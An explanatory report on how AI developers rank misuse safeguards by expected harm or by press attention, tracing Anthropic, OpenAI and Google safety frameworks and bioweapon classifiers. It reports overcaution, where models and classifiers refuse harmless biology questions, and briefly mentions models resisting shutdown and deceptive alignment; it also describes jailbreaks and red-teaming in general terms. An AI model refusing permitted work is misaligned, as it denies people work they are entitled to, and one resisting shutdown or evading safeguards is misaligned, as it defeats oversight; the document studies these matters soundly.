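# Institutions that steer AI safeguards toward expected harm

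## Safeguards, headlines and expected harm

AI safeguards are measures that stop people from using an AI model to do harm. Developers of large models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train their models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that screen questions and answers, watch accounts for signs of abuse, and decide who may use a model. This work takes staff and computing power, and it frustrates users when a safeguard blocks a harmless question. Because staff, computing power and users' patience are limited, a developer has to choose which harms to guard against first.

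Developers can prioritise safeguards by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. They can also prioritise them by how press-salient a harm is, meaning how readily it draws news coverage, whatever its expected size. The two rankings can disagree, most of all over attacks that could kill thousands of people but have not happened yet. Since 2023, several institutions have emerged that could hold developers to the ranking by expected harm. Companies publish safety frameworks that tie stronger safeguards to stated levels of dangerous ability. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California has a law, SB 53, that other states have echoed. Government institutes test models, and bounty programmes pay outsiders who find ways past the safeguards against biological and cyber attacks. Judging whether any of these has shifted developers'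 effort, and whether developers would have shifted it anyway, first requires knowing what that effort consists of.

### The layers and their costs

The most severe misuse that developers plan for involves cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts current defences into five practices. Developers filter dangerous material out of the text a model learns from, and later train the model to behave safely. Once the model is in use, they monitor it and control access to it. Before release, they evaluate what it can do, and the results inform the release decision and the design of the other safeguards.

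Training a model to refuse is not enough, because people can get past its safeguards with certain ways of prompting, called jailbreaks. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests to a given model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires a universal jailbreak to work consistently on a majority of the target questions in a domain. Breadth matters because a person trying to make a weapon has many questions, and a jailbreak that gets only one answered is of little use to them.

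Developers add classifiers, which are separate models or probes that read prompts and answers and block those that a written set of rules defines as harmful. Anthropic runs them on every request to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, and passes most of the requests they block to a weaker model. The first version of Anthropic's system added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic say that the added computation and refusals limited its use. Their replacement reads every exchange with a probe that needs very little computation, and runs a larger classifier only on the 5.5% or so that look suspicious. It refuses 0.05% of requests. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of bioweapon classifiers at close to 5% of the expense of running some models,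 and worried that competitors could save that money by switching theirs off.

Some of those refusals are false positives, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, and biologists encounter many of them. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes how Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, a question about a laboratory method for clinical metagenomics, the sequencing of microbes in patient samples. Its predecessor and four models with openly downloadable weights answered the question, one of them for five cents. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, makes a similar complaint. The user had left OpenAI's coding agent to work overnight before a deadline, and it stopped with a notice that eligible researchers could apply for special access.

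Better engineering removes some of these errors but probably not all, because beneficial and harmful biology overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Its developers had to isolate components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The request gives a classifier little information about the person who sent it. Access control is meant to supply that information. The company checks who someone is and gives verified life scientists looser safeguards. The vetting takes staff time, and scientists have to wait for it.

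Monitoring catches some of what the automatic checks miss. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, noted that the company had blocked these users though no law required it to. Few people know the science well enough to judge such cases.

The same people are needed to measure uplift, which is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude with its safeguards off. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and Anthropic estimated uplift from the difference between the groups' scores. Someone with a written plan is still some way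 from having a weapon, and this kind of trial doesn't measure how many people would want to try to acquire one.

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the science for governments, compares layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every layer has holes, but the next layer may stop an attack that gets through one. It is unclear how much the layers stop together in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

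### Why attention and expected harm part

People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) used it in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* to explain how whole societies can come to fear the wrong things.

What Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade usually starts with a striking event. People who know little about the risk adopt the beliefs of others who seem alarmed, which is an informational cascade. Other people have doubts but go along in public because they want approval or fear blame, which is a reputational cascade. Each expression of alarm makes the danger easier to recall, and therefore more plausible to the next listener. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start this combined process availability entrepreneurs. Competition in the press speeds it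 up, because an outlet that holds a frightening story to check it falls behind rivals that don't. One of their cases is Alar, a chemical used on apples. A cancer scare cost growers many millions of dollars and led parents to have their children tested, over a risk that Kuran and Sunstein consider minor.

They were writing about legislators and regulators, but it takes only a short inference to apply their point to an AI company. A reporter can get an ugly answer out of a chatbot in an afternoon and publish the screenshot. Customers and politicians will see it, and the company's staff will spend the following week dealing with it. When a classifier prevents a biological attack, there is no similar image to publish. As of January 2026, Amodei wrote, attackers had used language models, but not for biological attacks, so people have no such attack to remember.

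Kuran and Sunstein thought some cascades do good by overcoming public indifference to long-neglected problems, but they objected that a government under sudden pressure loses the ability to set priorities. They cited an estimate that the United States could save 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost by spending its safety budget differently. As remedies, they mostly proposed expert bodies and rules of procedure. A committee of Congress would rank risks against each other. Agencies would submit their evidence to outside peer review and weigh costs against benefits, to slow measures that do little good. Kuran and Sunstein also took up Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer's idea of a group of trained risk managers with authority to divert resources from small problems to large ones.

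These arrangements all rely on precommitment, in which people decide in calm conditions how they will act under pressure. In a safety framework, a company likewise states in advance which dangerous abilities will trigger stronger safeguards. If the commitment holds, the week's news should not change which safeguards apply. The analogy is weak on independence, because a company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, whereas Breyer's managers would have sat outside the agencies whose priorities they corrected.

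There is also a case against leaving the ranking to experts. Kuran and Sunstein granted that people may legitimately find one risk less acceptable than another of the same size, a point on which they differed slightly from Breyer. They added in a footnote that when events are hard to predict, experts with scientific models tend to be more overconfident than laypeople who understand how little they know. That finding makes it harder to justify ranking AI risks by expected deaths.

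### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer faces two harms, with invented figures for each. Harm A causes 500 incidents a year, each with a 1% chance of a death, so its expected toll is 500 × 0.01 = 5 deaths a year. Harm B has a 0.1% chance each year of killing 100,000 people, so its expected toll is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 deaths a year, twenty times larger. Where the developer should spend the next hour of work also depends on how much that hour would reduce each toll.

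| Work (invented figures) | Hours | Expected deaths averted per year | Averted per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve harm A | 1,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cut harm B by 10% | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Cut harm B by 25% | 10,000 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Cut harm B by 50% | 10,000 | 50 | 5 |

If the work on B is difficult and cuts its harm by only 10%, the developer does better to start with A, even though B is the larger harm. The choice shifts toward B at a 25% cut, or as the easy work on A runs out. If each further 1,000 hours halves the remaining harm from A, the second thousand averts 1.25 deaths and the third about 0.6, which is less than work on B would avert even with a 10% cut.

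Nobody knows whether the 0.1% is right. If the true figure is 0.01%, a 50% cut in B averts only half a death per 1,000 hours, and A is clearly better. If it is 1%, even a 10% cut averts ten. Ten years without an attack would do little to settle the question, since that has a probability of 99% if the yearly chance is 0.1% and 90% if it is 1%. The best objection Amodei knows to his worry about bioweapons is that the people who would gain most from a model's help may not want to use it this way, because a biological attack takes months of patience, may infect the attacker, and is hard to aim. He answers that the motive has to arise only once, and that casualties could run into the millions. The objection and the reply are both reasonable, and they leave room for estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

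This uncertainty is part of the case for working on harms in the news. The developer can count harm A's incidents, change something, and see within months whether the count falls. The people harmed are real and can complain. Deaths are also a narrow measure, since an incident that kills nobody may still ruin someone's life, and counting such harm would raise A's total. These points don't make publicity a good guide to priorities, but they do mean that working on a widely reported harm is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

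### Signs that effort has moved

Outsiders cannot observe a risk falling from 0.1% to 0.05%, but they can sometimes observe what a developer gives up to reduce it. Four useful signs are the compute the developer spends, the expert hours it buys, the false positives it accepts, and the releases it delays or restricts.

The published figures for compute spent on safeguards do not measure the same thing. Anthropic's 23% was extra computation on top of running the model, while Amodei's 5% is a share of the total cost of running it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. The same OpenAI system screens images and video and reviews conversations about self-harm and biology, so the 16% cannot be attributed to any one harm.

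Expert hours are easier to assign. Cunningham and colleagues report about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, or attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Every target question was about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) topics.

The launch of Fable 5 is the clearest case of accepting false positives. Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and released it with a classifier so broad that it blocked almost all biology queries. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows that the safeguards lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 93% to 56%, and its rank from second to 94th. In August Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which then diverted about 85% fewer biology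 requests in the company's own tests. The classifier still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design.

At launch, Anthropic also restricted the model's release, which burdened biologists, instead of delaying it for all users. Anthropic says a delay would have lasted weeks or months while it refined the safeguard. Even so, users' patience has limits. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that a day after the launch, Anthropic walked back a different policy, which had covertly limited the model's use for AI research.

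All four signs are inputs, and they can fall even as the safeguard becomes harder to break. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that extract answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Between the older system and the new one, the rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, while the computing overhead fell to 3.5% of its previous level. Someone tracking only compute would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic was becoming less committed to the problem. These are Anthropic's own tests, and it discloses a limitation. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

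A safeguard that is hard to break may still prevent little harm if an attacker can get help elsewhere. The metagenomics question on bede.im was harmless, but the pattern of answers would matter if the question were dangerous. If a freely downloadable model gives the same help, the guarded model adds nothing to what an attacker can do, and blocking its answers mostly inconveniences honest users.

### When the catastrophic harm is also in the news

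Bioweapons are a large harm in experts' judgement, and they also make headlines. Amodei's essay drew what Fortune (2026) called a tremendous amount of buzz on social media. When Anthropic published its five biology cases in September, the technology site Tom's Guide covered them in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The next day, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) covered the wider subject for the news site Axios in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*. A company that cared only about its reputation would therefore have good reason to guard against bioweapons too.

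Some of this coverage starts with the developers. Kuran and Sunstein expected to find availability entrepreneurs in business as well as among activists, with motives that could be selfish, altruistic or both. A company that publishes warnings about bioweapons makes the danger easier for the public, legislators and its own staff to call to mind. The company is then partly responsible for later pressure on it to act, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

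Cases where publicity and expected harm would lead to different decisions are more telling. Cyberattacks that use AI have already happened, some on a large scale, but Amodei still puts biology first because he thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. The Fable 5 classifier is another case, since complaints about blocked biology questions gave Anthropic a reason to loosen it sooner.

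Developers were already putting heavy effort into safeguards for bioweapons and offensive cybersecurity before most of the new rules could affect them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of safeguards by the research group FAR.AI, names these as the two areas where developers have done the most safeguard work. A law or code that focuses on the same two areas may direct developers to work they had already chosen to do.

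## 2023 to 2025: Company frameworks set weapons thresholds

Some of this early work followed rules that developers had written for themselves. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework built around capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. All three set thresholds for help with biological weapons, but they disagreed about several other harms, including persuasion.

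### How an if-then commitment works

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model can do a named dangerous thing, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. Anthropic credited the approach to ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company first names an ability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model with that ability would need. It then checks whether each new model is notably more capable than the last one it fully tested. One sign is a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computation. Another is six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

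A model that meets either condition gets a fuller assessment. Anthropic (2024) said in version 2.0 that testers should use a model without its safety training, because refusals could hide what it can do and an attacker might get past them. The testers also forecast whether the results would improve before the next round.

The company then has to show that the model is well short of the threshold. If it can't, it treats the model as having crossed it. The company may then release the model only after it applies the stronger safeguards, tests them against persistent attempts at misuse, and checks that the model doesn't need the next level of protection.

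This burden of proof matters most for attacks that have never happened, because a developer that waited for evidence of harm might not act until the first attack. Under Anthropic's rule, doubt about a test result is enough to require the safeguards, whether or not anyone outside the company is worried.

### Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 to 2.2

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. Its commitments covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that wouldn't have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic addressed misinformation, bias and toxicity in other parts of its safety work.

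Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It put its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2. A level 2 model might provide bioweapon information that a search engine couldn't, but too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself autonomously.

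Anthropic's first tests covered bioweapons. Before the company released a level 3 model, world-class experts would have to attack it and fail to get significant help toward a catastrophe. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. The company committed to pause training or delay release if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

Anthropic also tried to avoid overshooting a threshold between tests. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and set the tests to give a warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute of the dangerous level. If the dangerous level were 6 units, the warning would come at 1. A model tested at slightly under 1 would not trigger the warning, but it would be tested again at slightly under 4, before reaching 6.

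In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the broad trigger for level 3 with separate thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. The weapons threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. The company reasoned that many more people could then cause such damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to keep up. This is close to an argument from expected harm, since each attack would be as severe as before but more people could attempt one.

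Anthropic made a weaker commitment on cyberattacks. It promised to keep assessing models' ability to carry out sophisticated attacks, but set no threshold and no fixed safeguards. It thought the abilities it was monitoring this way might not need stronger safeguards, for example because defenders could use them too.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. The March revision added a second CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme (Anthropic 2026, version history). The May revision narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. That month, Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards for the first time.

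### OpenAI's bar for severe harm

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. OpenAI rated each model, both with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. It would release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and would continue developing one only if that score was high or below. The framework covered catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals", without specifying a number.

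Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it set the threshold high so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude".

Most AI harms that make the news fall below this bar. A fake intimate image, a scam or a chatbot conversation that encourages self-harm can ruin or end a life, but each case usually affects one person or a few. OpenAI also requires a category to meet four other criteria before tracking it. There must be a plausible route to the harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, and an outcome that people couldn't have achieved with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy once it begins. This last criterion makes it hard to include harms that build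 up case by case, because a developer could step in before the total reached thousands.

The bar is based on severity, and probability matters mainly through the word "plausible". In the invented example from the first section, harm B could kill 100,000 people and would clear the bar at a yearly chance of 0.1%. It would still clear the bar at 0.001%, although its expected toll would then be one death a year, compared with five for harm A. OpenAI's filter therefore keeps work on catastrophes from having to compete with work on smaller harms, but it doesn't establish how much work a remote catastrophe deserves. Harm A isn't necessarily ignored, since OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below the bar.

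Measurability also affects which risks OpenAI tracks. The company moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to a research list, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. Biological and chemical weapons share a category, but OpenAI prioritized biological tests because biological attacks could be more severe.

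The high threshold for that category resembles Anthropic's. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. At the critical threshold, where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

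### Google DeepMind's capability levels

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had seven thresholds across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would cross one of the two biosecurity thresholds by significantly helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and the other by helping an expert develop a new threat that could cause a very severe incident.

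Google DeepMind (2025) widened the biosecurity category in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework to cover all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It dropped autonomy as a separate category and added deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. A model now reached the weapons threshold if it could substantially increase a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause a mass casualty event.

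Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) changed the wording again, this time referring to uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The definition therefore covers probability as well as severity, but Google gives no figures for either in the framework and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

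Google also considers how often people have attempted related misuse when it decides whether safeguards are strong enough, so a low rate of attempts could justify weaker safeguards. Past attempts are a reasonable guide to frequent harms but a poor one to rare catastrophes, because years without an attack are weak evidence that the risk is low.

| Framework | Abilities with thresholds | Persuasion or manipulation |
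|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse, starting with bioweapons; autonomous replication | No threshold |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | CBRN weapons; automated AI research | Left out |
| OpenAI beta, December 2023 | CBRN; cybersecurity; persuasion; model autonomy | Tracked at four levels |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Removed |
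| Google 1.0, May 2024 | Biosecurity; cybersecurity; autonomy; machine-learning research | No threshold |
| Google 2.0, February 2025 | CBRN; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; deceptive alignment | No threshold |
| Google 3.0, September 2025 | CBRN; cybersecurity; manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment (exploratory) | Exploratory threshold |

### Persuasion and manipulation

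OpenAI initially treated persuasion as a priority. While the company was drafting its framework, OpenAI's Aleksander Madry submitted a statement to the US Senate that listed "individualized persuasion" first among four catastrophic risks. Under the beta version of the framework, a model would score medium if it could write something as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and high if it could match a person able to change opinion across a whole country. OpenAI could not have released a model that scored high without safeguards that lowered its score.

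Version 2 removed the category. OpenAI argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society, and that the risks don't meet its definition of severe harm. It still investigates influence operations and prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. But persuasive ability no longer has a threshold that can delay a release.

Five months later, Google moved in the opposite direction. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for models that could cause severe harm by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. They said it built on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) covered this new risk category but led with the risk of a model that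 blocks people from shutting it down.

Google noted that harm from manipulation develops more slowly than in other scenarios and that society can defend itself. It saw these as reasons to avoid very costly security measures, and recommended the same security level as for CBRN and cyber. Some of the same features had led OpenAI to drop persuasion from its framework, since OpenAI thought a risk that needed a response from society should be handled elsewhere. Anthropic also left persuasion out, but because it didn't think anyone understood the ability well enough yet.

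Google has kept its manipulation threshold exploratory. Google DeepMind (2026) described an experiment that randomly assigned participants to a baseline without AI or to one of two kinds of AI steering, and compared their attitudes before and after. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier for significant but not severe harms. So far the tier covers CBRN weapons and the risks of AI research and misalignment, but not manipulation, although many manipulation cases people worry about would probably cause harm at that level.

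### What Anthropic hoped the policy would do

Anthropic (2026) later described how it had originally expected the policy to work. Inside the company, requiring certain safeguards before a model could launch was meant to make building them part of the work of launching, and to help a growing organisation understand that they mattered.

Anthropic also hoped for a race to the top, in which other companies would adopt similar policies that might become industry standards or inform laws. And it hoped thresholds would create consensus about risks. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would apply its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected to need governments' help at the highest levels of risk, where one company could not provide enough protection.

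The documents give some support to the idea of a race to the top. OpenAI acknowledged in its beta framework other companies that had published responsible scaling policies, and it wrote in version 2 that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Google cited both companies. But the three also shared influences. ARC Evals advised Anthropic and, under its new name, Google. The White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading developers in July 2023, and Britain held a summit on AI safety that autumn. In its update for the summit, OpenAI announced a Preparedness team to track frontier risks. Anthropic's example probably made the frameworks more alike, but it is harder to say that OpenAI and Google would have had none without it.

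The thresholds were less successful at producing the hoped-for consensus. Anthropic conceded in 2026 that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, which weakened its case to outsiders.

### Vague thresholds and self-judgement

Critics had raised the problem of vagueness early. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz was glad OpenAI had published the beta version of the framework and thought it better than he had expected. But he found it very vague in several places and thought its critical thresholds were too high. He also warned that it would work only if OpenAI followed its spirit and didn't game the measurements.

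Google drew harsher criticism, including an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. Another post there, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, objected that Google had mentioned possible safeguards without publishing a plan for responding when a model triggered its tests. Google DeepMind (2024) had said only that its response should consider the overall balance of benefits and risks.

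Later versions address some of this. OpenAI, which had called its first thresholds speculative, quantified severe harm in version 2 but kept a similarly demanding critical threshold for new biological threats. Google's version 2.0 recommended a security level for each misuse threshold and required an internal body to approve a written safety argument before general release. But Google became less definite about pausing. In 2024 it wrote that it "would" put release or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols, if safeguards weren't ready, while in 2025 it wrote that its response "may" include a hold.

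Anthropic's rule about doubtful results is a better way to handle vague thresholds, because their vagueness does less damage if the company applies the safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed one. Anthropic says it has done this in ambiguous cases.

But the company still decides what counts as ruling it out. Under version 2.0, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a model is safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. If they decide to release a model, they must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governing body. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

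Anthropic's review of its first year shows the strengths and limits of this arrangement. The company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it hadn't explicitly designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That reason is plausible, and Anthropic didn't have to publish the lapses, but the same company found them, judged how serious they were and relaxed the testing requirement.

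### What had moved before a model reached a threshold

Until the spring of 2025, the frameworks mainly changed what developers tested and planned. Anthropic said in 2023 that its policy did not alter current uses of Claude, and the safeguards for level 2 overlapped substantially with what it had already promised the White House. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models had so far been safe to release in the areas it tracked because, even without safeguards, they weren't capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks.

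The companies did considerable work on testing. Anthropic consulted biosecurity experts to develop its bioweapon evaluations. OpenAI (2025) said its Preparedness team's job was to identify, forecast and quantify dangerous abilities and potential catastrophic risks, while other teams monitored the use of its products. Google DeepMind (2025) reported using its framework to evaluate Gemini 2.0. Some of this testing would have happened without the frameworks, since Anthropic had tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risks before its policy took effect, and Google was already running chemical, radiological and nuclear evaluations that its first framework did not include.

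Companies rarely made public commitments of resources. OpenAI had pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, but for research on aligning superintelligent AI, a different problem from misuse. Anthropic estimated that its level 3 security standard would require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks, but this work concerned theft of the model more than misuse by customers.

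Anthropic's plans for misuse safeguards were further along. In October 2024 it said that its teams were already building a four-layer system aimed particularly at CBRN misuse. The company would control access, screen prompts and answers in real time with classifiers, monitor conversations afterwards with more powerful models, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. It called this description non-binding. This is the best evidence that a framework had begun to redirect engineering work before a model reached a threshold, because the teams were building to a standard that Anthropic had set a year earlier. But Anthropic was already worried about bioweapons when it wrote the policy, and it might have built much the same system without one.

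## 2025: Developers switch on bioweapon classifiers

Anthropic put its planned defences into use in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The company had not established that the model could help a novice build a biological weapon, but it could not rule that out. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July. By that summer both companies were screening users' conversations for help with bioweapons, which took extra computing power and led them to refuse some harmless questions.

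### The threshold Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic decided on the safeguards before it had results for the model. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the weapons threshold that the older protections were sufficient, but it had improved on some tests that stand in for bioweapons work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to protect its next most advanced model more heavily, even if it hadn't determined that this was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to have to refine them once they were running.

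Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Trials with novices also showed gains. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (Perrigo, 2025), Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company was not sure the model was risky but thought it was close enough to the line to prefer caution. He singled out biology because of the potential severity, saying that most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions.

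Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold. Instead it extended them to later models, and by January 2026 Amodei listed Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as having needed the same protection.

### What the safeguards leave out

Anthropic kept the scope narrow. It said at the launch that the new measures were not meant to address harms unrelated to CBRN weapons, stop non-universal jailbreaks, or keep people from getting single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. The threshold covers all CBRN weapons, but the classifiers at first covered only biological ones. Kaplan told Perrigo that even within biology, the company was not trying to block every weapon that might kill people but wouldn't cause a pandemic.

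These limits follow from how Anthropic thinks an attack would happen. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a non-expert who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that leaves the model confused is of little use to such a person. Anthropic acknowledges weaker protection against someone who needs only a little guidance, or who takes a route to a weapon that the company hasn't concentrated on. It considers these cases less likely but isn't certain. For instance, a novice might get a good plan in one sitting and then spend months carrying it out without the model.

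Anthropic also had to interpret its own rule that safeguards be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. It took this to mean identifying the most likely paths to a weapon and placing significant obstacles in them. It rejected a stricter reading that also covered unlikely paths, because the burdens would be out of proportion to the benefits and could take effort away from its other work on risk. Anthropic wrote that nobody could yet make confident numerical statements about the expected damage. It was ranking harms by severity and likelihood with help from biosecurity specialists, but it lacked the figures to calculate expected harm.

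The classifiers' scope still suggests that Anthropic was not mainly concerned with headlines. A company that was would first stop its chatbot from reciting the formula for a nerve agent, because that makes an easy news story. Anthropic left such questions largely to its existing refusal training and focused its new effort on long chains of technical questions, which few reporters would know how to ask or be able to assess.

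### OpenAI's High designation

In June 2025, OpenAI predicted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its upcoming models would reach its High threshold, and said it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It was already running early versions of those safeguards on models it rated below the threshold, including o3. That gave it time to improve the monitors and fix problems in its human review procedures.

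On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and do multi-step research. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. The evidence for this classification was mixed. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the model did no better than its predecessors on a test of virology troubleshooting, but testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found it stronger on tasks that depended on searching the literature. It got four of ten very hard questions of that sort right, while o3 averaged 1.5.

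OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of small gains could push a model past it. This reasoning addresses a weakness in thresholds, because a developer that compares each model only with the last one may never see a gain large enough to act on. In August, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, the same designation for the same precautionary reasons.

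After the designation, OpenAI had to argue that its safeguards were good enough, because it could no longer rely on what its models were unable to do.

Those safeguards start from a written taxonomy of biological content. OpenAI trained the model to refuse any help with weaponisation, and to withhold detailed, practical help with research that could serve either medicine or an attack. It can still give general scientific explanations. Outside the model, a fast classifier flags text about biology. A slower reasoning model then determines where the flagged text falls in the taxonomy and whether the user may see it. This two-stage check covers all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, exchanges with outside tools and final answers.

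In OpenAI's tests, the fast classifier caught 96% of biological content. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI says it accepted such errors to catch more dangerous content. The figures don't measure how often ordinary users are wrongly flagged, because ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline cases.

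The High threshold in OpenAI's framework concerns novices, but the specialists the company consulted worried about experts who might use the model to modify a known pathogen. OpenAI also addressed that scenario before launch, though its framework did not require it to.

### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's classifiers also start from a written document. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the company (2025), describes the method. The team wrote a constitution, a plain-language list of what a model may and may not help with. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas aren't. The harmless categories matter as much as the harmful ones, because without them a classifier tends to flag anything about chemistry.

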